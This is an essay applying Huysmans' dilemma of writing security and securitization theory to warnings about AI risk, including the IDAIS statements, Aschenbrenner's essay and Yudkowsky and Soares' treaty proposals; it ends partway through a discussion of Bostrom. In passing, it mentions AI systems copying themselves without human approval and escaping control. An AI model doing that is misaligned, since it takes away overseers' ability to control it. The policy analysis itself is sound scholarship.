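# Huysmans' normative dilemma of writing security and what it means for warnings about AI risk

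## Huysmans' argument that naming a threat can help create it

Scholars face the normative dilemma of writing security when they study how an issue such as immigration became a security matter and wish it had not. Discussing immigration in terms of security may strengthen the connection they object to, but avoiding the subject leaves an important political development unexplained. Jef Huysmans, a scholar of international relations, set out the problem in the 1990s in his work on migration in western Europe. People who warn about advanced artificial intelligence can face a version of this dilemma, since a warning meant to bring about careful regulation may encourage governments to treat the technology as a matter of national survival.

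Huysmans starts from securitization theory, which the Copenhagen School, a group of researchers around Ole Wæver and Barry Buzan, began developing in the late 1980s. Securitization is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies measures outside normal politics.

### Securitization theory

During the 1980s many scholars wanted to extend the idea of security beyond armies and borders to the environment, welfare and migration. In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), Wæver objected that they kept two assumptions of the tradition they criticised: that security exists before anyone talks about it, and that more of it is always better. He argued that, because of the word's history, applying it to a new subject brings in an image of threat and defence in which the state plays a leading part, which is "not always an improvement" for a problem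 like environmental damage.

Wæver proposed treating security as a speech act. Such language is performative, meaning that saying something does it, as saying "I promise" makes a promise. A state representative who calls a development a security problem claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary to block it. The claim is justified by survival. A threat to a state's independence outranks every other question because a state that loses its independence can no longer decide anything else. Wæver took this reasoning from Clausewitz's account of war, in which each side must commit all its forces because the result will settle everything that follows. Politicians can apply it to the economy or culture without any fighting.

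The group had developed the theory further by 1998, when it published *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. *A Critical Application of Securitization Theory* (Charrett, 2009) summarises this version. A speaker makes a securitizing move by presenting something as a threat to the survival of a referent object, the thing to be protected. This is usually a state, but it can be a cultural identity or, in what the school later called macrosecuritization, humanity as a whole. The speaker asks for extraordinary measures that break the normal rules of politics. The move becomes securitization only if the relevant audience accepts it, which depends on the wording, the speaker's standing and the nature of the threat.

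Three years earlier Wæver had given the speaker a larger role, writing that "something is a security problem when the elites declare it to be so." But he also stressed that such a declaration can fail, and his main example was Eastern Europe. For decades the communist governments there had responded to unwanted change by declaring the existing order in danger, with tanks available if needed. In 1989 the elites lost confidence, nobody issued the call to order, and the regimes collapsed from the centre. Wæver preferred "less security, more politics", or desecuritization, which means returning an issue to ordinary debate and bargaining.

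Wæver also saw a problem for scholars. He wrote that the terms of the security debate lock people into talking about security, which strengthens its influence on their thinking even when they write as critics. Huysmans focused on this problem.

### How the dilemma arises

Huysmans first addressed the dilemma in *Migrants as a Security Problem*, a 1993 paper issued by the political science department in Leuven. It discussed the dangers of handling mass migration as a security matter at a time of rising popular and state racism. A chapter with the same title followed in 1995, in a volume on migration and European integration. Huysmans (1998) gave the fuller argument in French, in *Dire et écrire la sécurité* ("speaking and writing security"), and cited the 1995 chapter at the sentence stating the dilemma. An English version, "Defining Social Constructivism in Security Studies", appeared in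 the journal *Alternatives* in 2002.

Huysmans' argument grew out of his unease about a colleague's project. In *The Politics of Insecurity* (2006), he recalls that in the early 1990s the colleague wanted to find out whether the danger politicians saw in migration was real or imagined. This made Huysmans uneasy whichever answer the colleague hoped to reach. Wæver, Buzan and two co-authors also had worries about their own concept of "societal security", which covers threats to a group's identity. They admitted that its closeness to fascist ideology was troubling, but kept it because they thought they had to take that risk to understand what was happening in Europe. Huysmans quotes their admission at length and then argues that the problem goes deeper than the choice of one concept.

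Huysmans starts from the claim that calling drugs a major security problem in our cities changes their social meaning, whereas saying that an apple is falling from a tree just reports an event. Calling immigration a security problem, he writes, brings in particular institutions such as the police, a particular kind of expert knowledge, and particular beliefs about whether different groups can live together without conflict. Security language also combines previously separate issues into one field of concern, as it did in 1990s Europe with terrorism, drugs, asylum, migration and the single market.

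No speaker controls these effects. A promise works because people share rules about promising, and a security statement likewise depends on rules that existed before the speaker made it. Huysmans calls such a set of rules a "formation", a word he borrows from Michel Foucault. The rules determine which statements count as statements about security, and they connect those statements to police forces, armies, newspapers and social movements, all of which add something of their own. Huysmans writes in the 2002 version, as quoted by Charrett, that language "brings social practices into a particular communicative, institutionalized framework". Many people's actions therefore create the security problem together, and the result may not be what any of them intended.

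A text can make something a security question without using the word "security". Huysmans' example is a five-year plan the British Home Office announced in July 2004. It listed more community support officers, electronic tagging, more fixed-penalty notices, lower asylum costs, and electronic surveillance of borders and ports aimed at terrorists and illegal immigrants. Nobody had to assert that asylum seekers were dangerous. Huysmans thinks it reasonable to say that the ministry made asylum a security question simply by placing it among measures against crime and terrorism.

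Critics in this field follow the same rules as everyone else. To be heard on the securitization of migration, they have to speak about migration and security, which also limits what they can say. Huysmans illustrates the consequence with an imaginary study of whether Turkish immigration correlates with the heroin market. To design the study, the researcher must make a political assumption before collecting any data, namely that a particular group of foreigners might have a special relation to a particular crime. If the study finds no correlation, readers learn that the suspicion was wrong, but also that it was sensible to check. The negative finding still leaves Turkish immigrants linked to heroin in a way that postal workers are not, since the same readers would find a study of heroin and postal workers bizarre.

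This criticism of criminologists becomes a dilemma, Huysmans says, when constructivist scholars, who hold that security problems arise through social interaction, see that it applies to them too. They may reject every statistic on migrant crime as unfounded and still add another text that treats migrants as a security matter. In the 2002 version that Charrett cites, Huysmans writes, "Speaking and writing about security is never innocent". But these scholars cannot drop the subject either, because ignoring the security side of immigration would be a failure of method. Older writers on national security, such as Arnold Wolfers, had asked how much security a state should seek and how far it should sacrifice other values to get it. Huysmans adds an earlier decision, whether to speak of the matter as security at all.

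Huysmans' argument challenges the Copenhagen School's description of its own work. According to Charrett, the analyst's job in the 1998 book is to observe who securitizes what, for whom and with what results, and analysts should not confuse this job with the politician's. If Huysmans is right, the analyst's statements also have securitizing effects, though usually weaker ones, so the two jobs differ in degree.

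### Correcting the facts and exposing contingency

Most people would first respond to talk that links immigrants to crime by trying to correct the record. Huysmans considers Monica den Boer's work on European policing a good example of this strategy. The critic first shows that criminologists' talk about immigrants helps to criminalise immigration, then argues that the talk distorts reality and that politicians have taken facts out of context and generalised wildly. Den Boer asked whether international crime, objectively assessed, was a greater threat to the member states than ten years before, or whether the attention to it served to justify new spending.

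Huysmans finds this inconsistent, even "schizophrenic". The analysis assumes that language is performative and that talk of migrant crime has real effects, but the criticism faults that talk for misdescribing reality, as if language only described things. He argues that a consistent constructivist cannot compare the public image of migration with migration as it would look outside all discourse, because migration becomes a public issue only through some way of talking about it. He grants that fact-checking has some critical value, but doubts that a true account would cancel the effects of the security talk.

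Other scholars show, without appealing to undistorted facts, that the threat was never inevitable because people could have described the situation differently. Some had interpreted American policy in the 1991 Gulf War as a search for a new enemy after the Soviet collapse. Lene Hansen had traced how Slovenian nationalists turned neighbours and rivals into enemies between 1980 and 1990, although they were not inherently enemies. Such work also recovers the views that were silenced when one description prevailed.

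Huysmans sees two weaknesses in showing that a security discourse is contingent. First, to map the discourse the scholar has to repeat it, sometimes at great length, and a contingent construction has effects as real as any other. A border fence still keeps people out even if the fear behind it was avoidable. Second, pointing out that another way of talking exists does not by itself weaken the dominant one, because the two compete politically and one side is much stronger. He cites the French political sociologist Didier Bigo, who had observed that defenders of human rights and advocates of security often agree on what is unsafe and differ only over the remedy.

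### Who has the power to speak security

Huysmans favours an approach that focuses on the conditions that make some statements about security effective, more than on the statements themselves. Anyone can call immigration a threat, but very few people can persuade others to treat it as one. He compares two accounts of who those few people are.

In Wæver's account, the people who invoke security are state leaders, who speak in the state's name and claim the right to act on security. Huysmans regards this as a classical realist view of international politics combined with a modern theory of language. He thinks it works reasonably well for diplomacy, where everybody knows who speaks for a state, but badly for societal security, where many people claim to speak for a culture or a nation. Wæver and his co-authors never say precisely who can do so successfully, only that speaking for society seems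 easier than speaking for the state.

Bigo attributes the construction of threats first to security professionals and only second to politicians. He studied police officers and other officials who had begun to cooperate across European borders against terrorism, drug trafficking and organised crime. While pursuing their own institutional interests, they built a transnational network that none of them had planned. Its members produced technical knowledge about threats that placed terrorism, crime, migration and asylum on one continuum, so asylum seekers could come to seem illegitimate by association with terrorists. Huysmans explains that in societies that trust technical expertise, people believe such officials because of the posts they hold. Hinz (2007), in *Security and the costs and benefits of manipulating analytical boundaries*, judges that Bigo's work repairs a serious gap in the Copenhagen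 theory, which offered little explanation of how security practices become institutions.

The focus on institutions also answers a complaint about the theory as a whole. Balzacq (2005) argued that the speech-act view is a poor basis for studying security practices in "real situations", partly because many people who invoke security do not sincerely mean what they say. Insincere claims are easier to explain if success depends on the speaker's position as well as on the words.

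For the scholar caught in the dilemma, this shows that not all security statements carry the same risk. In Bigo's theory, a text gains securitizing power when it takes the form of technical threat assessment. Bigo writes sociology about the people who produce such assessments, so his books should have much less of that power than a police report on migrant crime. Huysmans adds that explaining securitization through power has a political use, because people generally speak of power when they mean that something could be otherwise. He also criticizes both accounts for assuming that the logic of security stays the same whatever issue it is applied to. Scholars who use them therefore cannot detect a change in that logic when it is applied to the environment or migration.

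His endorsement is modest, "a slight preference", and he does not claim to escape the dilemma. Once Bigo's texts enter the fight over migration, other people will reinterpret them and use them in ways Bigo did not choose. Huysmans concludes that a constructivist has to accept the dilemma and can only hope to moderate the risk. Later scholars have been more optimistic and proposed ways of coping that Huysmans did not consider.

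### Whether the threat is real

A reader may object that this focus on language neglects whether the threat is real. If heroin dealers do use a certain migration route, the police need to know.

Huysmans accepts that the arrival of large groups of outsiders can be quite disruptive for an established community, but he argues that the disruption does not determine the response. Faced with the same number of refugees, a government can build schools and housing or send more patrols. It can see a refugee as someone with rights and a claim on compassion, or as someone to fear and keep out. Wæver also accepts that material facts matter. He writes that when a foreign army crosses the border, the word "security" is no use without adequate military strength, and that environmental threats are no less serious for being unintended.

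An audience can also accept a false claim of threat and disregard a true one. Balzacq and colleagues (2015) mention both George W. Bush's success in persuading most Americans that Saddam Hussein had active and easily deployable weapons of mass destruction and the very different reactions of states to global warming. Whether a threat is real is therefore a separate question from whether to treat it as a matter of security, and an accurate warning can have the same securitizing effect as an inaccurate one.

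Huysmans goes further in 1998 and rejects the idea of an undistorted account of migration and crime. This is the more doubtful part of his case. Shouting "fire" in a theatre is an act, but it is also a claim that is true or false, so a critic who studies a claim's effects and also checks its truth is not obviously confused. The dilemma depends only on the weaker premise that refuting a link can still leave it a respectable topic to discuss, which the heroin example makes plausible. Huysmans illustrates this effect but does not measure it, so its size remains an open question.

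Everyone who speaks of security runs some risk of securitizing an issue, but Huysmans finds a dilemma only when a person wants or has to speak of security in a political setting and also wants to keep the issue from becoming a security matter. An official who believes that a danger warrants emergency powers, and says so to obtain them, does not face this dilemma, whether or not the belief is correct.

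Deliberate securitization can also serve causes other than policing or the status quo. Security language sets priorities and mobilises people, so a campaigner might use it to draw attention to human rights. Some scholars, including Ken Booth, wanted to redefine security as freedom from oppression, which would make emancipation the thing to secure. Hinz finds the same discussion in the 2002 version, along with Huysmans' reservation that any alternative meaning has to compete within existing relations of power. A speaker's intentions alone cannot change what security language does. Huysmans judged that the prevailing rules in western Europe's asylum debate were conservative and rested on a vulgarised version of Thomas Hobbes's view of the human condition. In his view, even a well-meant appeal to security would therefore tend to sharpen the conflict between a supposedly native population and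 a supposedly foreign one.

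## Testing whether a warning about AI is a security claim

A frightening statement about AI is not necessarily a security claim. Securitization theory suggests five questions for telling the difference:

1. What does the speaker want to protect? The referent object may be a state, a group of allied states or humanity.
2. What does the speaker present as the danger? It may be an enemy, such as a rival government, or the technology itself.
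3. What measures does the speaker demand? Bombing a foreign data centre breaks the normal rules of politics, while testing a product before sale does not.
4. Who is speaking, and with what authority?
5. Which audience has to accept the claim before anyone can act on it?

An analyst should establish that someone made a securitizing move before asking whether an audience accepted it. A speaker who says that a state's survival is at stake and demands extraordinary measures is attempting national securitization. One who demands such measures to save humanity is attempting macrosecuritization. A speaker who describes a grave danger but asks only for precautions and regulation is using a risk framing. The speaker's authority and the audience then affect whether an attempt at securitization succeeds.

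### Security language in American documents

In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) drew a similar distinction in a study of 25 American texts, which they call speech acts. The texts came from government bodies, scientific organisations and independent experts, and CNN and *The New York Times*. The researchers labelled passages with 30 codes, such as "threat" or "regulation", and counted how often each code appeared and which ones appeared together.

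The texts were sorted with a scheme adapted from research on climate policy. In "threat-based securitization", a speaker describes direct harm to something valued and so justifies secrecy or unconstrained action. In "risk-based securitization", the speaker describes conditions that could lead to harm and so justifies precautions such as safety margins. In normal politics, the speaker weighs one good against others. Calling a risk framing a kind of securitization stretches the Copenhagen School's definition, which requires extraordinary measures.

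Their clearest contrast is between a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The commission's report mentioned China 696 times. "Militarization" made up 10.67% of all codings in the report and 1.60% in the executive order, while "regulation" made up 3.34% and 20.32% respectively. They conclude that the commission wrote about AI in terms of threats and defence, and the White House in terms of risks to manage. They attribute the difference mainly to the mandates of the two bodies. They also suggest that the party in power may matter, since most of the threat-based documents date from the first Trump administration, but they consider the evidence inconclusive.

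The percentages support few conclusions beyond the documents themselves. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells picked government texts that explicitly discussed AI in connection with national security, technological risks or emerging threats, so their collection cannot show how common such language is in American AI policy. A commission on national security would also be likely to write about the military. The paper reports no check on whether another coder would have labelled the passages the same way. Coding a text also cannot show whether an audience accepted its claims, so the study can identify securitizing moves but not completed securitization.

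In one of their less prominent results, the code "catastrophic" appeared with "control" 41 times and with "regulation" 19 times, but never with "militarization". "Adversary" appeared with "militarization" 18 times and with "regulation" once. At least in this small collection, writers discussed catastrophe alongside controls on the technology and kept military matters for passages about rivals.

### Warnings of extinction that stop short of emergency measures

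The same authors classify a widely circulated one-sentence warning as threat-based macrosecuritization, which is their most debatable reading. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories say that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories include the prominent AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and professors from Chinese universities.

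Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue that the signatories present AI as a threat to humanity's existence, call for urgent action and go beyond conventional risk management. They add that, by comparing AI with nuclear war, the signatories place it among dangers that governments have met with exceptional measures.

This reading is half right, because the referent object is humanity and the danger is to its survival. But the signatories name no measure, enemy or deadline, and mitigating risk is ordinary risk-management language. Governments often declare priorities without suspending any rules. The comparison with nuclear war and pandemics is ambiguous too, since governments have dealt with both through treaties, inspections and vaccination as well as through secrecy and lockdowns. In the press release, Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, spoke of guardrails, institutions and international cooperation,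 which are regulatory ideas, but he also wanted as much effort as the world had devoted to preventing nuclear war.

Huysmans' Home Office example gives some support to the view that the 2023 sentence is a security claim, since listing AI beside nuclear war could make AI a security question, much as listing asylum beside terrorism did for asylum. The sentence is therefore best described as an incomplete securitizing move. Its signatories declared that survival was at stake but left others to decide how to respond. For example, a regulator might introduce a licensing scheme, while a defence ministry might start a weapons programme.

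Scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings that Bengio founded with colleagues from China and the United States, have proposed much more specific measures. In Beijing in March 2024, they agreed on the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), in which they warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity". They proposed limits that no AI system should cross, including copying itself without human approval and helping people to design weapons of mass destruction. They called for governments to register the most powerful models immediately, and for companies to gain access to global markets only if an international audit found that their home country's rules met global standards. They also called for developers and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

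Six months later, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) called for developers of highly capable models to produce a "safety case", a quantitative argument that would convince other scientists that the design is safe. It also urged states to keep cooperation on safety separate from their competition over AI capabilities.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify the IDAIS statements as risk-based macrosecuritization, on the grounds that the scientists wanted to bring AI into ordinary government without extraordinary measures. But they also argue that a system in which governments register, monitor and control every AI model above a certain capability would probably require securitization first. The Beijing signatories came close to asking for such a system, since they wanted compulsory registration above certain thresholds and wanted governments to have "levers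 to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models".

The test is hard to apply because a measure is extraordinary only in comparison with something else. Compulsory registration is drastic compared with how governments treat most software, but unremarkable compared with the rules for aircraft and medicines. Anyone who applies the test should say which comparison they are making, because the verdict can depend on it.

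Vocabulary is a poor substitute for the question about measures. The fifth IDAIS meeting took place in London in April 2026, and its participants used much more of the language of threat. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), they warned of a "common threat" and of unprecedented risks to critical infrastructure and national security. They also identified hostile people, namely terrorists, criminals and lone individuals who might soon be able to carry out cyberattacks that once required the resources of a state. Yet in the full text, which Tsinghua University published in Chinese and English, the measures are mostly regulatory:

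- testing of models before release, and delayed release where the results justify it
- identity checks for users of models with the most advanced cyberattack capabilities
- mandatory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material
- protection of hospitals, power grids and other critical systems.

The London declaration's measures make it a risk framing in urgent language, though a reader who searched only for threat words would probably class it as a securitizing move. It names no rival state as the enemy, and its signatories give the United States and China a particular responsibility to coordinate. But by appealing to national security, the signatories also gave each government a reason to act alone, which their colleagues had avoided doing in Venice.

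### Emergency measures for a nation and for humanity

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who founded an AI investment firm, published his essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He expects superintelligence, AI far more capable than human beings, to bring a decisive economic and military advantage. In a summary reproduced in BMann Consulting's *Article*, he writes that "the free world's very survival will be at stake" in the race to build superintelligence. He predicts that the American government will start some form of its own AI project by 2027 or 2028. In passages quoted in Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), he also writes that superintelligence will become the country's "most important national defense project" and that poor security will soon hand key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party.

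Aschenbrenner's argument is national securitization, as Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also conclude. He wants to protect the United States and its allies from China through a state project on a wartime model. He also calls the control of AI systems much smarter than people an unsolved problem that could end in catastrophe, but this danger has a smaller place in his case for action. He uses "national security" 31 times and "humanity" 6 times. Of his seven uses of "existential", three refer to an "existential race" with China and only one clearly refers to the danger that AI poses to humanity. Word counts are crude evidence, since a writer can defend humanity without naming it, but here they are consistent with the essay's argument.

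Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares share Aschenbrenner's belief that superintelligence would be decisive, but draw nearly the opposite conclusion. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that it would kill everyone, including the people who built it, so the danger is the technology itself, whoever owns it. In an online supplement to the book, *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, they call AI development "a race to suicide" and deny that it is a race to military dominance.

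The measures they demand are severe. Asterisk's review *More Was Possible* reports that they would make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, and notes that companies train leading models on tens of thousands. Reason's hostile review, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, quotes their proposal that an international coalition destroy rogue data centres with "cyberattacks or sabotage or conventional airstrikes", even at the risk of nuclear war.

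Yudkowsky and Soares set out the legal terms in another supplement, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. States would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. An international agency would monitor every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025. States would also outlaw research that makes advanced AI more capable or cheaper to build, and the agency could keep track of the jobs and whereabouts of people who used to do such research. If any country, signatory or not, went ahead with banned AI development, other states could take "Protective Actions". These would be a last resort, normally after sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council, but Yudkowsky and Soares say that self-defence may require states to strike first.

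The book and its supplements contain a full attempt at macrosecuritization, though one could argue that the policies they propose are less exceptional than they sound. Transformer's *Book Review* points out that threats of military force implicitly back all international agreements, and criticises Yudkowsky and Soares for presenting their policies in the most shocking way possible. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the limited American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent. But a precedent for using force against a nuclear programme does not make such force part of normal politics, and few democracies monitor the movements of scientists because of what they know.

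None of these three men holds an office that would let him order the measures he describes, so each has to persuade officials. Yudkowsky and Soares are unusually clear about whom they need to persuade. They think a ban would hold if the leaders of countries such as the United States, China and Russia believed that their own survival depended on nobody building superintelligence.

### Whether predicting a race helps to cause one

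Aschenbrenner presents the government project as a forecast. He expects officials to need little persuading once they understand the technology. Critics of the essay have replied that the forecast is performative, because a government will start such a project only if it believes that the nation's survival depends on winning. An essay that spreads this belief makes the project more likely. Aschenbrenner himself expects superintelligence to be enormously expensive to build. Without the belief, governments might therefore not pay for it, and a pause might be easier to arrange than he assumes.

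A race can also begin or continue without a real competitor. During the Cold War, American officials feared a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that did not exist, and the Manhattan Project continued after the German bomb programme had failed. Critics fear that a government convinced it is in a race would find it hard to do what Aschenbrenner hopes, which is to stop and use its lead for safety work. They also cite Nathan Sears' finding that great powers tend to neglect dangers to humanity when they treat those dangers as national security matters.

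One good reply is that military and economic incentives may matter as much as rhetoric, or more. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, governments have a reason to pursue it whatever essayists write. Aschenbrenner makes the related argument that treaties are unstable because each side would be tempted to break out and would expect the other to do the same. The other good reply is that the truth of Aschenbrenner's claims about the pace of progress and about China doesn't depend on their effects, and a writer who believes them can't reasonably be expected to keep quiet.

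The critics have shown that the essay has the form of a securitizing move. To show that it helped cause a race, they would need evidence that officials acted differently because of it, or because of arguments like it. Governments' incentives do not settle the question either, because they depend partly on which description of superintelligence a government believes. For example, a decisive weapon is not worth racing for if it would also destroy its owner.

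### Which speakers face the dilemma

Huysmans' dilemma applies in full to researchers who want ordinary regulation. The IDAIS scientists, for example, have to describe a catastrophe to explain why AI needs more oversight than other software, but they do not want governments to treat AI as a weapon to acquire before their rivals do. Mentioning military and terrorist uses brings defence and intelligence agencies into the discussion, but leaving them out omits some of the best reasons for regulation.

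For these researchers, a technical report may carry more risk of turning AI into a security issue than a newspaper column does. This is an inference from Bigo's work on technical threat assessments, and nobody appears to have measured it for AI. If a laboratory test shows that a model helps untrained people make a pathogen, the result gives an official a specific danger, a number and a reason to restrict access, whereas an opinion piece on human extinction gives very little to act on. The London signatories want governments to build their own capacity for such tests, and the authorities to have early access to models that might be dangerous. The effect would probably depend on who receives the results. A health regulator could use them much as it uses drug trials, while an intelligence agency might also want the capability for itself.

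Advocates of emergency measures for humanity, such as Yudkowsky and Soares, are in a different position. They want leaders to treat superintelligence as a threat to survival, so they would regard securitization as a success. But an audience may accept only part of their message. An official might believe them about the power of superintelligence, doubt that it would kill its makers, and conclude that his own country should build it first. They try to prevent this by insisting that nobody can win the race, but they cannot control which part of the argument other people repeat. Aschenbrenner does not have this problem because he wants to protect the state.

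Critics who repeat a connection to deny it face the difficulty that Huysmans illustrated with the imaginary study of Turkish immigrants and heroin. A long argument that AI is not a contest for national survival still gives readers another text that links AI to national survival. Similarly, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found that even news articles opposed to calling AI an existential risk described global dangers that required decisive action to protect humanity.

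Scholars who study securitization also belong in this group. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells recommend dealing with AI through conventional politics wherever possible, but they label proposals for registration and audits "risk-based securitization", which makes ordinary regulation look like part of security policy.

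## Choosing how to warn, and what each choice costs

People who want to warn about AI without turning it into a security matter can keep quiet, describe a risk, speak for humanity instead of a nation, or ask openly for emergency measures within moral limits. They can also examine their own position before they write. Huysmans expected only to moderate the dilemma. Most of these approaches come from later work on disease, climate change and human extinction.

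### Silence and the example of HIV/AIDS

A researcher who says nothing adds no text that links AI to security, but a real danger may then go unaddressed. Avoiding the word "security" is a less reliable way to avoid this link, because a writer can make it without the word, as the Home Office did in its plan.

Campaigners and officials faced a similar choice over HIV/AIDS. Stefan Elbe, a scholar of international relations, examined their decision to present the pandemic as a matter of international security in *Should HIV/AIDS be securitized?* (2006). The gains he saw were greater awareness and more resources. Against them he set four harms:

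- Work on the disease could move from civil society to military and intelligence organisations, which have the power to override the civil liberties of people living with HIV.
- Governments would help other countries out of narrow national interest instead of altruism.
- States could give priority in AIDS funding to their elites and armed forces, because these groups maintain security.
- Calling the illness an overwhelming threat would work against efforts to make people see it as an ordinary condition.

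Elbe concluded that securitization theory cannot resolve the dilemma, but that people who know about the dilemma can still link AIDS to security in less dangerous ways. In another article, *AIDS, a Global Stake of Security*, he urged scholars and policymakers to acknowledge the pandemic's security dimensions.

The history of HIV/AIDS gives some support to both sides. The thesis *The HIV-AIDS national security nexus* describes early securitizations of the epidemic in Uganda and Thailand as beneficial, but it also describes hazards, including American and Soviet intelligence services' interest in the disease and a United Nations peacekeeping mission that probably spread HIV in Cambodia.

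Some of the harms Elbe describes have plausible counterparts in AI policy. A government that treats AI-assisted cyberattacks as a threat to the state might protect military networks first and hospitals later. Researchers from a rival country might also come under suspicion. But people were already dying of AIDS when campaigners turned to security language, so they could measure the harm from inaction. Keeping quiet about superintelligence is harder to judge because nobody can yet measure how much harm the silence might cause.

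Silence is also hard to keep up. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and tried to persuade colleagues not to publish on it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom explains in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that a scientist in Szilard's position can either withhold the reason for secrecy and persuade few people, or give the reason and spread the dangerous idea. Other scientists would soon have thought of the chain reaction anyway.

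Silence has failed if the danger grows while nobody funds protection against it, or if officials adopt the language of national survival anyway because they heard only from people who favoured it.

### Describing AI as a risk

A writer who chooses to warn about AI can present it as a risk instead of a threat. In *Securitisation and 'riskification'* (2012), Corry defines a threat as a direct cause of harm and a risk as the conditions that make harm possible. For AI, a hostile group with a hacking system would be a threat, while badly maintained software and untested models would be risks. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells used this distinction to sort the texts they studied.

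Corry uses the term "riskification" for presenting an issue as a risk, which leads to long-term precautions. He treats it as separate from securitization, with its own advantages and dangers. He developed the idea by critically examining claims that climate change had become a security issue.

He was responding to scholars who saw risk as the new form of security. They feared that talk of risk would make exceptional measures permanent and extend them to hypothetical dangers. An army can defeat an enemy and go home, but the conditions for a future disaster never disappear completely, so there is always a reason to keep the precautions and add more.

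Corry later raised part of this worry himself. In *Existential security* (2023), Hobson and Corry warn that adding risks to the politics of security might improve preparation for distant dangers, but might also produce "a deeper and wider securitisation than anyone would originally have wished for". This is compatible with his earlier position. Precaution on its own is ordinary government, and problems arise when officials apply the urgency and special powers of security to dangers that have no clear end.

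President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI shows how easily risk and security framings can mix. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells labelled 42.24% of their codings of the order "risk", but they also point out that it names national security as something AI could harm and sets AI apart from other risks.

Methmann and Rothe, in *Politics for the day after tomorrow* (2012), found that apocalyptic images of climate change rarely led to extraordinary measures and mostly supported routine risk management. They also argued that this routine management depends on those images for its legitimacy. If the same is true of AI, a regulator who speaks calmly about model testing may be relying on other people's warnings of extinction to justify the budget.

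Risk framing can therefore fail in two opposite ways. A government may do nothing about a risk that seems distant. Or precautions may spread to activities that have little to do with the original danger, until nobody can say what evidence would allow a government to lift them. A writer can guard against the second failure by proposing a date or a test result at which each precaution should lapse.

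### Speaking for humanity

The political scientist Nathan Sears thought that dangers to the whole species did belong to security, but that security should not centre on the state. In *Existential Security*, Sears (2020) argued that the national security frame could even make such dangers worse. He proposed a framework that would take humankind as its referent object and protect it against human-made threats to civilisation or survival. Sears wanted states and global institutions to protect both living people and future generations through mutual restraint and resilience.

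In his doctoral dissertation, Sears asked why great powers so often fail to act on such threats. He examined three attempts at macrosecuritization: the proposals for international control of atomic energy between 1942 and 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention between 1968 and 1972, and AI since 2014. No world government can speak or act for humanity, so the outcome depends on whether the great powers agree. Sears found that they tend to agree when they see humanity's survival as at stake, but that when each sees its own survival as at stake, they fear their rivals more than the common danger.

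He used three variables to explain which view prevails:

- how stable the distribution of power among states is
- how much influence domestic groups have over the state, and what they want from it
- what political leaders believe about the threat.

A person who warns about AI can do almost nothing about the balance of power. Warnings may change what leaders believe and strengthen one domestic group against another, but Sears' theory implies that even a well-written appeal to humanity can fail because of rivalry between states.

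Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about the bomb, and the American government went on to launch the Manhattan Project. According to Bostrom, many of the project's scientists favoured international control of the bomb after the war, but they no longer had any say in nuclear policy.

Sears' evidence has weaknesses. He counts a macrosecuritization as a failure when states do not respond strongly enough to reduce or neutralise the danger. The Copenhagen School would separate whether the audience accepts the claim from whether its response works. Governments might, for example, sincerely agree that AI endangers humanity and then choose a useless treaty. Three cases are also few, and scholars dispute how to classify one of them. In his tribute *Nathan Sears* (2023), Haydn Belfield asks whether the Biological Weapons Convention was a success, since the Soviet Union cheated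 and built the largest biological weapons programme in history. He suggests that the control of anti-ballistic missiles is a better example of great-power cooperation.

Hobson and Corry object to the idea of securing humanity at all. They first ask who would speak for it. People have often used the words "humanity" and "civilisation" to exclude others, whom they called savages. Talking about a single humanity also hides that some groups create much more of the danger than others, and some are much more exposed to it. The world remains divided into unequal states, so anyone who claims to represent everyone will speak from a particular position within it.

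Hobson and Corry's second concern is who would gain power. Whoever defines humanity and decides how to protect it gains authority over everybody else. They fear that a global security elite would exercise this authority within the existing international hierarchy, and so serve "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity". They also doubt that security can be separated from the state, because security practices of secrecy and exception developed along with national sovereignty. Sears assumed that the logic of security stays the same when what is being protected changes. Huysmans had criticised Wæver and Bigo for a similar assumption.

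Hobson and Corry consider Bostrom's "Vulnerable World Hypothesis" the most dramatic example of where uncritical talk of security can lead. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks readers to imagine that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

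The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from acting, no global authority can reliably solve coordination problems, and people's motives vary so much that a few would cause destruction even if it badly harmed them too. Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, a loss of more than half of global economic output for over a decade, or something equally bad.

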